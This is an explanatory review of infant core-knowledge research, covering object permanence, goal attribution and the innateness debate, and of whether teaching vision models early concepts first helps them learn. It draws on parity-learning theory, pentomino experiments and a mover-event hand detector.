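# Infant core knowledge as a starting point for vision models

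## What infants grasp early, and the proposal to teach it to vision models first

A vision model is a neural network (a program whose numerical weights are adjusted during training) that takes images or video as input. Some researchers propose training these models roughly the way infants appear to learn. The model would first acquire a few basic concepts, such as object, agent and goal, from signals in the video itself, and then use them to learn harder ones. Most current models instead learn from very large collections of pictures, video and text, without anyone deliberately teaching them the concept of an agent.

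Treger and Ullman (2025) set out the proposal in full in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. They start from what infants learn in the first year with little or no instruction. Between three and six months, infants begin to follow another person's gaze, although gaze itself is not visible in an image and the cues to it are faint. They also learn to recognise hands, which change shape constantly, and learn that hands move other objects. Some of these concepts seem to depend on others. Infants apparently need to grasp that one thing is in front of or behind another before they can grasp that one thing is inside another. Treger and Ullman conjecture that evolution favoured these early concepts because they are useful for later learning, and that a network with them should need less data and generalise better. They tested this on simple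 scenes and leave open whether the benefit would extend to large models and real-world tasks.

The proposal combines the claim that infants rely on a few early concepts with the claim that vision models would benefit from being taught those concepts first. Either claim could be true without the other. Infants may well rely on these concepts, while a network trained on far more data than any infant receives could learn them without being taught. Teaching them first could also help a model even if psychologists have misunderstood how infants think.

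### Core knowledge

The psychological side of the proposal draws heavily on the hypothesis of core knowledge, which holds that humans have a few early, possibly innate, systems for representing particular kinds of thing. Its leading proponent, the Harvard developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, describes six in *What Babies Know* (2022), for places, objects, number, the forms of living things, agents and social beings. She places them between perception and belief, because they work automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but represent properties that nobody can see directly, as beliefs do, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched. The systems also persist in adults whose beliefs contradict them. For example, one core principle is that lifeless objects change their motion only on contact, and adults still have the system that embodies it even though they know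 that the earth circles the sun without touching it.

Two of the six systems matter most for vision models. The object system represents inanimate objects as cohesive, bounded, solid and lasting things that move when something touches them. The agent system represents beings that start their own motion, pursue goals and cause changes in other things. An animal can get up and walk across a room without anything touching it to set it in motion, so the object system alone cannot predict its movement.

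Infants' early knowledge of objects is limited. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) describes a 1996 experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey in which two very different objects appeared alternately from behind a single screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, infants found one object and two objects equally surprising. They had seen the differences in shape and colour but did not use them to work out how many objects there were. A model with only this knowledge built in would represent objects as solid and lasting, but would have no information about what a duck or a shoe looks like.

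Carey disagrees with Spelke about the format of core knowledge. She holds that the core systems are iconic, or roughly picture-like, and that this limits what they can do, so infants must also have an innate system with a more language-like structure. Spelke answers with evidence from navigation in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024). Before a rat chooses a route, its brain runs through sequences of place cells, neurons that each respond to a particular location. Each sequence has separate parts, like a sentence, but forms a single simulated journey, like a picture. The disagreement matters in practice because anyone who wants to build core knowledge into a network has to choose a format for it.

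Much of the evidence doesn't show whether infants are born with these abilities or learn them, so "early concept" here means any concept that infants show signs of having in about the first year, regardless of its origin.

### Violation of expectation

Young infants cannot answer questions and are poor at reaching, so psychologists mostly watch where they look. The violation-of-expectation method relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that go against their expectations than at events that confirm them (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016). The experimenter usually begins with habituation, showing one event repeatedly until the infant's looking time drops, commonly by half. The infant then sees two test events, one that fits some rule about the world and one that breaks it. If infants look longer at the event that breaks the rule, the experimenter infers that they expected the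 rule to hold.

That inference is the weak point, because infants also look longer at things that move more, things that are new to them and, when they have not finished taking something in, things they have seen before. An experiment has to rule out these low-level preferences before its result can be evidence of what infants know.

In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed sixteen infants of about four months a rod that slid back and forth behind a wooden block, which hid its middle. For half of these infants, the rod was two aligned pieces with the gap hidden. After the infants had habituated, they saw two displays in alternation without the block: a complete rod, and two short rods with a gap between them. Infants who had taken the original for a single rod should find the broken one new. Their interest revived strongly for the broken rod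 and not at all for the complete one. A comparison group of sixteen other infants, who had first watched a display in which only the top of the rod moved, looked equally at the two tests, so the broken rod was not simply more attractive.

In further experiments, when the visible parts stood still, matching colour, aligned edges and a simple shape were not enough for infants to perceive one connected object. They relied on the parts moving together. In later work that Spelke reviews in the *Précis*, infants rode in a moving chair that kept pace with the rod, so its image stayed in the same part of their visual field. They still perceived one rod, so they were responding to movement in the scene rather than across the eye. For vision models, this is a reason to use video, because a still photograph lacks this cue.

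The best-known test of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, had a more disputed history. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that infants lack it until about nine months, because younger ones will not lift a cloth to get at a toy underneath. But that task requires coordinating two actions, so Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, wanted a test that required neither. They habituated 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. They then placed a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone, then swung back to reveal the box in its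 original place. The illusion was created with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen.

The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. An infant who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible event, because its shorter swing was the new movement. In a control experiment with 22 other infants, the box stood to one side, out of the screen's path, and the infants showed no overall preference.

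Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a different explanation. They treated looking time as a general level *L* with three adjustments. The first, *CS*, is added if the screen's rotation differs from the one in habituation and subtracted if it does not. The second, *CB*, works in the same way for the presence of the box. The third, *P*, is added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. For infants habituated to the bare 180-degree swing, the two test events then give:

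- impossible event: *L* − *CS* + *CB* + *P*
- possible event: *L* + *CS* + *CB* − *P*

The difference is 2(*P* − *CS*). It is positive if impossibility surprises infants (*P* above zero), but also if impossibility does not affect them and they prefer the familiar rotation (*CS* below zero). The 1985 comparison alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Bogartz and his co-authors therefore habituated 36 infants, 12 to each of three events, and tested every infant on four events. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, they varied the number of familiarisation trials, and infants with fewer trials were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation. The researchers concluded that novelty and familiarity explained the looking times and that impossibility had no effect.

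The original control experiment counts somewhat against the explanation that infants looked longer at the full swing because it was familiar. With the box out of the way, they should still have preferred the full swing, but they did so only on the first pair of trials, and only if they saw the full swing first. The groups were small on both sides of the debate. The case for object permanence at five months does not depend on the drawbridge experiment, however. Spelke points out in her *Response* that reaching experiments support the same conclusions about infants' object representations, and that studies of animals that can move about soon after birth support many of them too. A 2024 meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues, cited in O'Doherty's *Modelling Infant Development* (2026), found that perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infants' looking. If so, both camps were partly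 right, and experiments should always control for perceptual novelty. The same caution applies to tests of neural networks, which use prediction error in place of looking time.

### From moving by itself to having a goal

In the central experiment on agents, from 1998, the American psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a person reaching for one of two objects. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) gives the example of a bear on the left and a ball on the right. The person reaches for the bear several times, and then the objects swap places. Next, the person reaches either to the left, where the ball is now, or to the right, where the bear is now. Infants of six and nine months looked longer at the reach to the left. They seem to have understood the earlier reaches as directed at the bear and not at a spot on the left. Psychologists call this goal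 attribution.

The reach that held the infants' attention repeated the old movement, so a preference for new movements would have produced the opposite result. Woodward argues in a later review that the findings are also not readily explained by the hand simply drawing attention to the object it touched, because infants respond differently to the same kind of event depending on whether cues suggest that the agent is animate or that its action has a goal. Treger and Ullman note that infants in the original experiments showed almost no preference when an inanimate object took the place of the person.

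*Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005) tested two explanations of how infants understand goals. Infants might learn about goals from people, whose hands are a familiar sight by six months, and only gradually extend the idea to other things. Or they might have a specialised system for reasoning about anything with the right features, whatever it looks like. The study tested five-month-olds, the youngest infants then known to attribute goals to human agents. The infants first saw a box start to move across a table by itself. In a version of the Woodward test with the box as the actor, they then expected it to keep going for the object it had gone for before. This result favours the specialised system, since a plain box has no hand or face for an infant to generalise from.

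The experiment is the clearest illustration of the aim of the proposal for vision models. The infant sees the box start moving without a push, which is easy to detect, and classes it as an agent. Because agents have goals, the infant takes the object the box approaches to be its goal. When the objects trade places, the infant can predict where the box will go, although nothing in the box's appearance gives a clue. The early concept of an agent leads to the concept of a goal, which allows a prediction that would otherwise require many examples of how boxes behave. Treger and Ullman later built a network version of the Woodward test around this chain of inferences.

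Seeing an object move by itself changes infants' other expectations too. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* (2013) describes another experiment by Luo and colleagues with five-month-olds and a box. Infants who had seen only a hand move the box were surprised when it reversed direction, stayed put when something hit it or hung in mid-air when released, but infants who had seen it move by itself were not. The article also collects findings, mostly from little-noticed control conditions, that a simple self-started movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to attribute a goal. They also use other cues, such as repeated action on the same object and movement towards one object in preference to another. A network given only the rule "self-moving means agent" would therefore have a useful first guess but would sometimes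 be wrong.

### Innate or learned

By four or five months an infant has had hundreds of waking hours to look around, so none of the experiments above can show that the concepts are innate. The meaning of "innate" is also disputed. Spelke's current definition, which she revised in reply to a critic, counts a cognitive system as innate if it is present and working at the infant's first effective informational encounter with the things it applies to. This definition allows a system to develop before birth from activity the brain itself generates, but it excludes knowledge of objects that is learned from encounters with them.

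The best evidence for innateness in this sense comes from newborns. In work that Spelke cites, newborns perceived a partly hidden rod as complete, but only when it moved in rapid stroboscopic jumps, the kind of motion that a structure beneath the cortex processes. *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), a review, reports that infants a couple of days old prefer to look at simple shapes that move as animate things do, starting by themselves and changing speed. These abilities are modest, since a newborn may look at a self-moving dot without attributing a goal to it.

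Bremner, Slater and Johnson, in *Perception of Object Persistence*, describe innate core knowledge as a dominant account of how infants understand objects, but it has critics on opposite sides. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how the systems come to exist in a particular child. Spelke replies that they set an impossible standard by asking researchers to treat every form of stimulation as potentially crucial until it is ruled out. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, think her six systems are too few to explain where human concepts come from.

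The main positive alternative is statistical learning, which means picking up regularities and probabilities from experience. Jenny Saffran and colleagues demonstrated it in eight-month-olds in 1996. Aw, Lee and colleagues (2025) add a new argument for this side in *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences*. They trained neural networks on video from cameras that children wore, and argue that an ability's early appearance is poor evidence that it is innate if a learner with few built-in assumptions can acquire it from what children see. The argument is sound, but it only removes a reason to think that infants must be born with the knowledge and leaves open whether they in fact learn it.

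A narrower dispute is whether infants need experience with an action to understand its goal. Some researchers think infants understand other people's reaches through their own, and several studies find that infants with more skill in an action are better at recognizing it as goal-directed. But the infants in Woo's experiments inferred the goals of reaches without first-hand experience of reaching. A 2014 study, *Goal representation in the infant brain*, likewise found that infants encode the goals of actions they cannot perform. Experience with an action may therefore improve infants' ability to recognize its goal, even if the ability doesn't depend on it at first.

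The newest evidence comes from a 2026 study in which O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of 101 awake two-month-olds as they looked at 36 pictures from twelve categories, animate and inanimate. They found rich visual categories already present in the part of the cortex that handles object recognition. That is earlier than many psychologists would have guessed, but infants can still learn something in two months. O'Doherty considers nature versus nurture a false choice and asks how much each contributes. The newborn studies make some innate contribution likely for objects and for the detection of animate motion. This is less clear for goals, because those findings come from infants who already had months of visual experience.

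### How vision models ordinarily learn

In supervised training, a vision model learns from answers that people provide, such as the word "cup" beside a picture of a cup. In self-supervised learning, a program computes the answers from the data instead. It might hide part of a video frame and have the network fill it in. Because the program has the hidden part, it can measure the network's error and adjust the weights to reduce it, millions of times over, without anybody labelling anything. Aw and colleagues gave their network one frame and a few patches of another and trained it to predict the rest. Such a task doesn't specify what an object is, but a network will predict how patches move better if it represents which ones belong to the same body. Training may therefore produce something like the concept of an object as a by-product.

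The other question is whether the network learns intermediate tasks before the final one. In end-to-end training, the error on the final task alone adjusts all of the network's weights. If the task is to predict where an actor in a short film will go next, the network could learn that animate and inanimate actors behave differently, since this would reduce its errors, but it might instead memorise cases or use a partial shortcut. In staged training, it would first learn to tell animate from inanimate actors and then use that distinction to make the prediction. A model can be both self-supervised and end-to-end, for example when its only task is to fill in missing video.

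### Three ways of building something in

People who say that a researcher has "built in" what infants know may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Built-in content is the most literal approach, in which the designer gives the network a concept, or part of one, ready-made. For example, the designer might tag each actor as animate, or use an architecture that represents every scene as a set of separate bodies. If Spelke is right about core systems, they are built-in content in the infant. The natural test is to remove the content, train the network on the same data and see what it can no longer do.

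A designer who builds in a learning signal gives the model a way to detect some simple event and a rule for treating it as a label, but no concept of a hand or an agent. For example, when one moving patch of an image reaches another and sets it moving, the first patch is often a hand, so a network that can detect these "mover events" can collect probable examples of hands to learn from. Newborns' attraction to self-moving shapes could work the same way, by drawing their attention to examples of agents for later learning. Predicting missing video also provides a learning signal, but a general one that singles out no particular concept. Researchers disagree about whether the more specific signals add anything to it.

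The third possibility is a curriculum, in which the designer chooses the order of training but leaves the network and its learning rule unchanged. Simple concepts may come before harder ones, or coarse input before fine. Infants get the second kind of curriculum without anyone planning it. Their vision is blurred and weak in colour at first, they see the same few faces and objects over and over, and they spend much of the day on their backs. An experimenter can test whether order matters by presenting the same material shuffled or in reverse.

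Experiments often vary the order of training, the concepts taught and the learning signal together. Training a network on animacy first and prediction afterwards sets an order, but it also involves choosing animacy as the concept to learn and usually supplying labels for it, so any improvement could come from the labels rather than the order. These distinctions also bear on the dispute over infants. A baby born with only an urge to watch whatever moves by itself, who learned everything else about agents from watching, would have an innate learning signal but no innate concept of an agent.

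## Theory: when learning a simple concept first makes a harder one learnable

Treger and Ullman suggest two ways in which early concepts could make later learning easier. First, discovering useful concepts can be a demanding part of learning, so a learner who already has them has less left to do. Someone new to economics, for example, has to grasp supply, demand and incentives before much else makes sense. Second, early concepts may split a task into easier pieces. A network starts from random weights, and the more complex the function it has to learn, the more data it will probably need and the less likely it is to end up near the right answer. If each piece is simpler than the whole, learning the pieces first should be easier than learning the whole task at once.

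Theorists have proved versions of this second idea for some artificial tasks, but the proofs depend on assumptions that a real visual task may not meet. A small example helps show which assumptions matter.

### The Woodward test as an exclusive-or

In Treger and Ullman's network version of the Woodward test, the network predicts which side the actor will go to once the objects have swapped places. Under the rules of their dataset, an animate actor follows its object to the other side, while an inanimate actor repeats its earlier path. There are four cases:

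| Previous side | Actor | Next side |
|---|---|---|
| left | inanimate | left |
| left | animate | right |
| right | inanimate | right |
| right | animate | left |

This function is exclusive-or. If "right" and "animate" count as 1, and "left" and "inanimate" as 0, the answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Suppose the four cases are equally common. A learner who knows only that the actor last went left can only guess, because one of the two matching cases ends on the left and the other ends on the right. The same is true of a learner who knows only that the actor is animate. Neither input is correlated with the answer, but the two together determine it.

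Now suppose the learner isn't given the animacy of each actor. It receives only the actor's identity, such as "girl" or "suitcase", as an arbitrary code. Each actor then has one hidden bit that the learner must work out. With 40 actors, there are 2⁴⁰ ways to sort them into animate and inanimate, or about a trillion. A learner that already had the form of the rule would need just one example per actor, to check whether that actor changed sides. An untrained network has to find the rule and the hidden bits together, and neither improves its predictions without the other. It also couldn't determine whether a forty-first actor was animate without a visible cue, such as the actor moving by itself. A network that receives the animacy label has only the four rows to learn, and they apply to every actor. The label simplifies the function and also provides 40 bits of information that the other network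 has to extract from examples.

### Why more bits make the problem harder

Exclusive-or is the two-bit case of parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. In the harder version that theorists study, only some positions count, and the learner does not know which. If ten positions count, knowing the values of nine does not help predict the answer, because the tenth can always reverse it.

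This is a bad fit for the way neural networks learn. In gradient descent, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These values form the gradient, and the algorithm moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The method needs small improvements that lead towards the solution.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient reveals about the function that a network has to learn. They drew the target at random from a set *H* of candidate functions, no two of which are correlated, and asked how much the gradient differs from one target to another. For standard measures of error, they proved that

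variance of the gradient ≤ *G*² / |*H*|

where *G* limits how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights, and |*H*| is the number of candidates. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated and the theorem applies. A string of *d* bits has 2ᵈ possible parities. At 30 bits that is more than a billion, and the gradient is almost the same whichever of them is correct. The bound holds for any architecture. In their experiment, a simple network made no progress beyond guessing at around 30 bits.

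The examples contain enough information to identify a parity, since solving simultaneous equations can do so from little more than *d* error-free examples. The obstacle is therefore the training method, and this obstacle has known exceptions. The formal result on whole training runs assumes that the algorithm receives each gradient with a tiny error. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, can learn parities in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the number of bits. But this requires very small batches and carefully constructed starting weights, unlike the random ones that most networks start with.

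*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) shows that one broad class of gradient-like methods needs at least on the order of *nᵏ* examples to learn a parity of *k* unknown bits out of *n*. With 30 bits in all, and ignoring constants, this lower bound is roughly 900 examples if the parity depends on two of them and about 600 trillion if it depends on ten.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the same steep rise in a task with images. Each image showed a straight line sloping up or down, and the system had to give the parity of the slopes in a group of *k* images. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. When the researchers trained both on the final answer alone, the system learned with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 training steps. When they also trained the first network to recognise the slope of each line, the system learned within 2,500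 steps. Their measurements suggested that training on the final answer alone failed because, from three images onwards, noise almost entirely drowned out the useful part of the gradient.

The Woodward test combines two bits, as in the successful two-image case, so parity theory gives no reason to expect ordinary training to fail on it. If a network does struggle, the more likely causes are the hidden bit for each actor and a shortage of examples. The theory would apply more directly to a scene whose outcome depended on many hidden facts, but only if those facts combined as they do in parity. In most everyday scenes, getting some of the facts right probably improves the prediction a little, and gradient descent can build on that.

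### What intermediate labels guarantee

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a network can succeed with help, which does not follow from a proof that it fails without help. In their main example, the answer depends on half of the *d* input bits. The network has to produce the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then the parity of each pair of those results, and so on until one value remains. With eight input bits, four of them relevant, it produces two intermediate results and a final answer, each by a simple exclusive-or.

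During training, the network sees the correct result of each earlier step. At test time it has to rely on its own results, but the chance of a wrong final answer is no greater than the sum of the error rates of the separate steps. For a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, the researchers established the following:

- With labels for all the steps, the network can reach any error rate *ε* above zero after a number of updates that is polynomial in *d* and 1/*ε*.
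- Without those labels, the error rate stays near the 50% of random guessing for almost every choice of relevant bits, unless the number of updates is exponential in *d*.

The second statement covers full gradient descent, which computes the gradient over all possible inputs, so it does not rule out the specially prepared networks described above. Wies and colleagues extended the first statement to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided there is a label for each logic gate in a circuit that computes it. If standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography or complexity theory hold, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn without these intermediate labels. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on parities of increasing length. It learned the 32-bit task easily with intermediate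 labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) measures the benefit more precisely for a model that applies one learned rule *T* times in a row. If the training examples include every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on *T*, for any family of rules of limited complexity. If they include only the final answer, the number can grow in proportion to *T*, but no faster. This penalty is much smaller than the exponential one for parity because it counts only the data required, not the computation needed to find the rule. That computation can be the main obstacle. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) points to chains of simple linear rules that are computationally hard to learn from final answers, even though a single step is easy to learn.

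A network may not need to write out the steps once it has learned them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training in stages can teach a transformer a parity function that it could not otherwise learn with polynomial resources. The number of stages grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant bits, so 256 bits take eight stages. This result is the closest formal counterpart to the proposal for vision models, since the later stages use abilities learned in the early ones.

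Splitting a system into parts can also make it easier to test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, consider driving, where failures must be extremely rare. If the system is a single block, confirming that it fails no more than once in a billion cases takes on the order of a billion test cases. Suppose instead that an accident requires three parts to fail together, that each part fails once in a million cases, and that one part's failure makes another's at most 1.1 times as likely. The chance of all three failing is then at most about 1.3 in 10¹⁸, and engineers can check each part with a few million examples. The calculation assumes that they know the right parts and that the failures are nearly independent, which they would not be if heavy rain disabled two detectors at once. It also doesn't show whether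 training will succeed.

### *Knowledge Matters* and its sequels

The best-known experiment on intermediate concepts in vision predates most of this theory. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) made black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing three pentominoes (shapes made of five squares). Each shape could appear in any of four rotations and two sizes. A network had to decide whether all three were the same shape, so it had to recognise the shapes and compare them.

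The researchers divided each image into 64 blocks. The lower part of their network processed each block separately, and the upper part combined the results. In one condition, they first trained the lower part to name the shape in each block, or to report that the block was empty. In the other, they trained the same design on the final yes-or-no answer alone. The error rates on new images were:

| Training images | With shape labels | Final answer only |
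|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Random guessing gives 50%. Decision trees, support vector machines and a basic convolutional network (the standard design for images at the time) stayed close to that level at all three sizes. The network without shape labels made no errors on its training images, so it had fitted them without finding a rule that worked on new ones. After a long search for better settings, a larger version cut the error with 80,000 images to 6.7%.

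The network needed shape labels only at the start of training. The researchers removed them after a single pass through 40,000 images, when its error on new images was still 39%, and eighteen passes later it made no errors. Generic pre-training, in which the lower part of the network learned to reconstruct image blocks without labels, left the finished networks performing at chance. Methods of learning without labels have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones. It does show that a network can learn to reproduce an image without acquiring the concept that a later task needs.

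Gülçehre and Bengio thought that training without the labels tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead attributed a similar failure in their own experiment to gradients that contained too little information.

Better training methods later removed most of the difficulty. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) solved the task perfectly without shape labels, using a generic network with 98.5% fewer parameters (adjustable weights) than the original. They used newer techniques for setting the starting weights, keeping signals within a suitable range and adjusting the size of each update. They also trained on 486,000 images, but the error was only 1% with 80,000. The original network also began to improve when they trained it for more than a thousand passes through the data. This suggests that the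 shape labels had partly compensated for the limits of training methods at the time.

Ramapuram and Webb then made the task harder. In one version, an image contains eight symbols of four types, and the network must decide whether they can all be matched in pairs. ResNet-34, a widely used image network, averaged 79% accuracy after up to 100 million examples. A new design that tallies the kinds of feature present across the whole image reached 100%. It was given no labels for the symbols, but its designers chose its structure with the problem in mind, so the architecture supplied some of the knowledge that labels had supplied before.

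In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) tested a simpler version of the pentomino task, with two shapes per image. A plain network learned to judge shapes it had never seen, without any curriculum, if training substantially changed its internal representations. Networks whose representations stayed close to their random starting point needed far more training shapes. Adjusting the training settings can therefore sometimes make a task learnable that seemed to require teaching another concept first.

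### Whether anyone has to supply the concept

The case for teaching concepts first assumes that somebody knows which concepts to teach. In the parity proofs, the designer knows and labels every intermediate step, and the number of labels grows with the length of the input. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of labels would give a similar advantage. The proposal for vision models relies on a small set of concepts, such as animacy, goals and containment.

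Breaking a task into steps can make it harder to learn. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that takes many examples to learn, although applying any of them twice always gives the same trivial result. A learner that has to predict only the final result doesn't need to learn the rules. Training a network one part at a time also doesn't help if the early parts have the wrong target. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a three-layer network that has to learn a parity of four bits. Training the layers one after another on the final answer fails because the first layer alone receives no useful gradient, but training them all together worked in small experiments. The layer-by-layer training lacked a simpler task for the first layer, such as the parity of two bits.

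The other assumption is that large networks will not find the intermediate concepts unaided. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a small transformer that had to follow a path through a graph and received a reward only for the correct endpoint. They proved that if enough of the training problems are short, the transformer learns to work through the path one point at a time and can then handle longer paths. If short problems are too rare, learning is infeasible. Nobody has to label the intermediate steps, but the training data must include easy cases. Ordinary video contains plenty of those, such as a dog crossing an empty room, so a large model might pick up animacy from them without being taught it separately.

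The broadest objection comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with built-in human knowledge of a subject. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and other features by hand, then abandoned them for networks that learned their own. In his account, built-in knowledge usually helps at first but later stops helping and holds back further progress. He would rather build in ways to discover concepts than the concepts themselves. The history of the pentomino task fits this pattern well, since better general methods and more images achieved most of what the shape labels had.

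The usual reply is that built-in structure helps when data are limited, and the pentomino results support this. With 40,000 images, the labels cut the error from 36.0% to 3.1%, but with 80,000 images and newer training methods, they could lower it by only about one percentage point. Treger and Ullman likewise found that their ordinary network improved with more examples, though it did not catch up even with the most they tried. Data can be scarce even for a model trained on billions of images if the events that matter are rare or if, as in driving, the tolerable failure rate is tiny.

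Sutton's objection is strongest against built-in content such as animacy labels, because people must supply the labels and the network can never correct the designer's choice of categories. It is weaker against a simple learning signal, which leaves the network to discover the concept from video.

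## Models that learn hands, gaze and containment from a built-in signal

*From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) gives the best-developed example of such a learning signal. It describes a program that learned from video to find hands, and then to judge where people were looking, without labels for either. Shimon Ullman later set out the wider proposal with Treger.

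The three chose hands because infants learn about them early, yet they were very difficult for computer vision programs of the time, partly because hands rarely stand out in a picture. The program collected likely images of hands by detecting "mover" events, in which one moving region of the image makes another move or change. Infants are sensitive to this kind of motion.

### Detecting a mover event

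The program divides each video frame into square cells of 30 by 30 pixels. A hand in these videos was roughly 40 pixels wide, a scale that the researchers chose to match the eyesight of infants of three to six months looking at a hand up to two metres away. For each pair of successive frames, a standard algorithm estimates the optical flow, meaning how far and in which direction each pixel has moved. The program reports a mover event in a cell when four things happen in order:

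1. The cell is stable for at least two seconds.
2. Motion flows into the cell and then out of it within one second.
3. The cell is stable again for at least two seconds.
4. The cell now looks different from how it looked before the motion.

Suppose a toy bear is sitting on a table. If a hand enters the bear's cell and leaves with the bear, the cell then shows only the table, and the program records a mover event. If the hand only waves over the bear, the cell looks the same afterwards and the program records nothing. The rule needs no concept of a hand, or even of an object, because the program only tracks pixels as they move from one cell to the next.

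Other movements can satisfy such a simple rule. A ball that starts rolling by itself, for instance, may cross a cell and leave it changed. Harari's doctoral thesis, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2012), describes several extra checks. One requires the motion to have begun before it reached the cell, because all the parts of a rigid object start moving at once. Another rejects an event if at least half of the surrounding area is moving, as when a whole body goes past.

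In about 15 minutes of video, the detector caught 116 of 128 occasions when someone picked up an object or put one down. It also raised 124 false alarms, 73 of them on the actor's body and 44 on objects moving by themselves. Many of those objects had hit and moved something else, so they met the definition of a mover even though they weren't hands.

### From tagged regions to a hand detector

When the program detects a mover event, it cuts out a 90-by-90-pixel patch around the cell and tracks it for two seconds, which adds views of the same hand as it turns and opens. The researchers trained a standard classifier to distinguish 2,500 of these patches, presumed to be hands, from 2,500 patches of the surrounding areas, presumed not to be. Only about 65% of the presumed hands were hands. The classifier worked despite these errors, probably because hands resemble each other more than the mislabeled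 patches do.

The project used 30 black-and-white videos totaling about 65 minutes. On test videos of people moving their hands freely, the first detector had 97% precision at 2% recall, meaning that 97% of the regions it marked were hands, but it found only one hand in fifty. It had learned mainly from grasping hands, because those are the ones that cause mover events.

To find the rest, the program used two classifiers that supplied training examples for each other. One used the appearance of the image patch. The other used body context, following a chain of features from the face through other parts of the body to where a hand should be. If a hand had an unfamiliar shape but the arm was in a familiar pose, the context classifier could find it and provide a new training example for the appearance classifier. The context classifier learned new arm poses from familiar-looking hands that the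 appearance classifier found.

In each round, the program took its most confident detections, tracked them for up to two seconds and retrained both classifiers on the resulting patches. It used the top 2% of detections in the first round, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. After three rounds, it performed nearly as well as the same classifiers trained on hands that people had marked in the same videos. At 90% precision, its coverage of the full range of hand positions rose from 22% at the start to 55% after one round and 81% after three. When Harari removed either tracking or context, only the first round brought a significant improvement.

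The researchers trained the detector on seven videos and tested it on the eighth, then repeated this with each video as the test. But the eight videos showed only four people, so the person in the test video had usually appeared in training too. The test is therefore better evidence that the detector could handle new poses than that it could handle new people.

### How other cues compare

Ullman and his co-authors also tested whether more general methods would pick out hands. They counted the hands in 2,500 image regions selected by each method. The table also includes a method from Harari's thesis that the journal article left out.

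| Cue | Share of selected regions that were hands |
|---|---|
| General object detector | 0.2% |
| Visual saliency (regions that stand out from their surroundings) | 0.5% |
| Image fragments typical of pictures of people | 1.8% |
| Fastest motion in the frame | 16.8% |
| Space-time interest points | 38.1% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

The first three figures are low partly because nothing in those methods particularly favors hands over cups or faces. The motion cues are stronger baselines. Half of the "fastest motion" regions came from a video in which people only walked about and the mover detector found no events. A hand detector trained on the fastest-moving regions reached 27% precision at 2% recall, compared with 91% for one trained on mover events from the same videos.

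Space-time interest points are places where the image changes sharply in both space and time, such as the tip of a limb at the peak of its movement. This cue does not depend on one thing moving another, yet well over a third of the regions it selected were hands. Mover events were clearly better at finding hands, but their advantage over this cue is much smaller than their advantage over the three static cues.

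Ullman and colleagues compared mover events with a few other ways to select image regions, none of which was a large network trained to predict video. Their tests therefore don't support their general conclusion that concepts such as hands "do not emerge without domain-specific biases", meaning built-in preferences for particular kinds of event.

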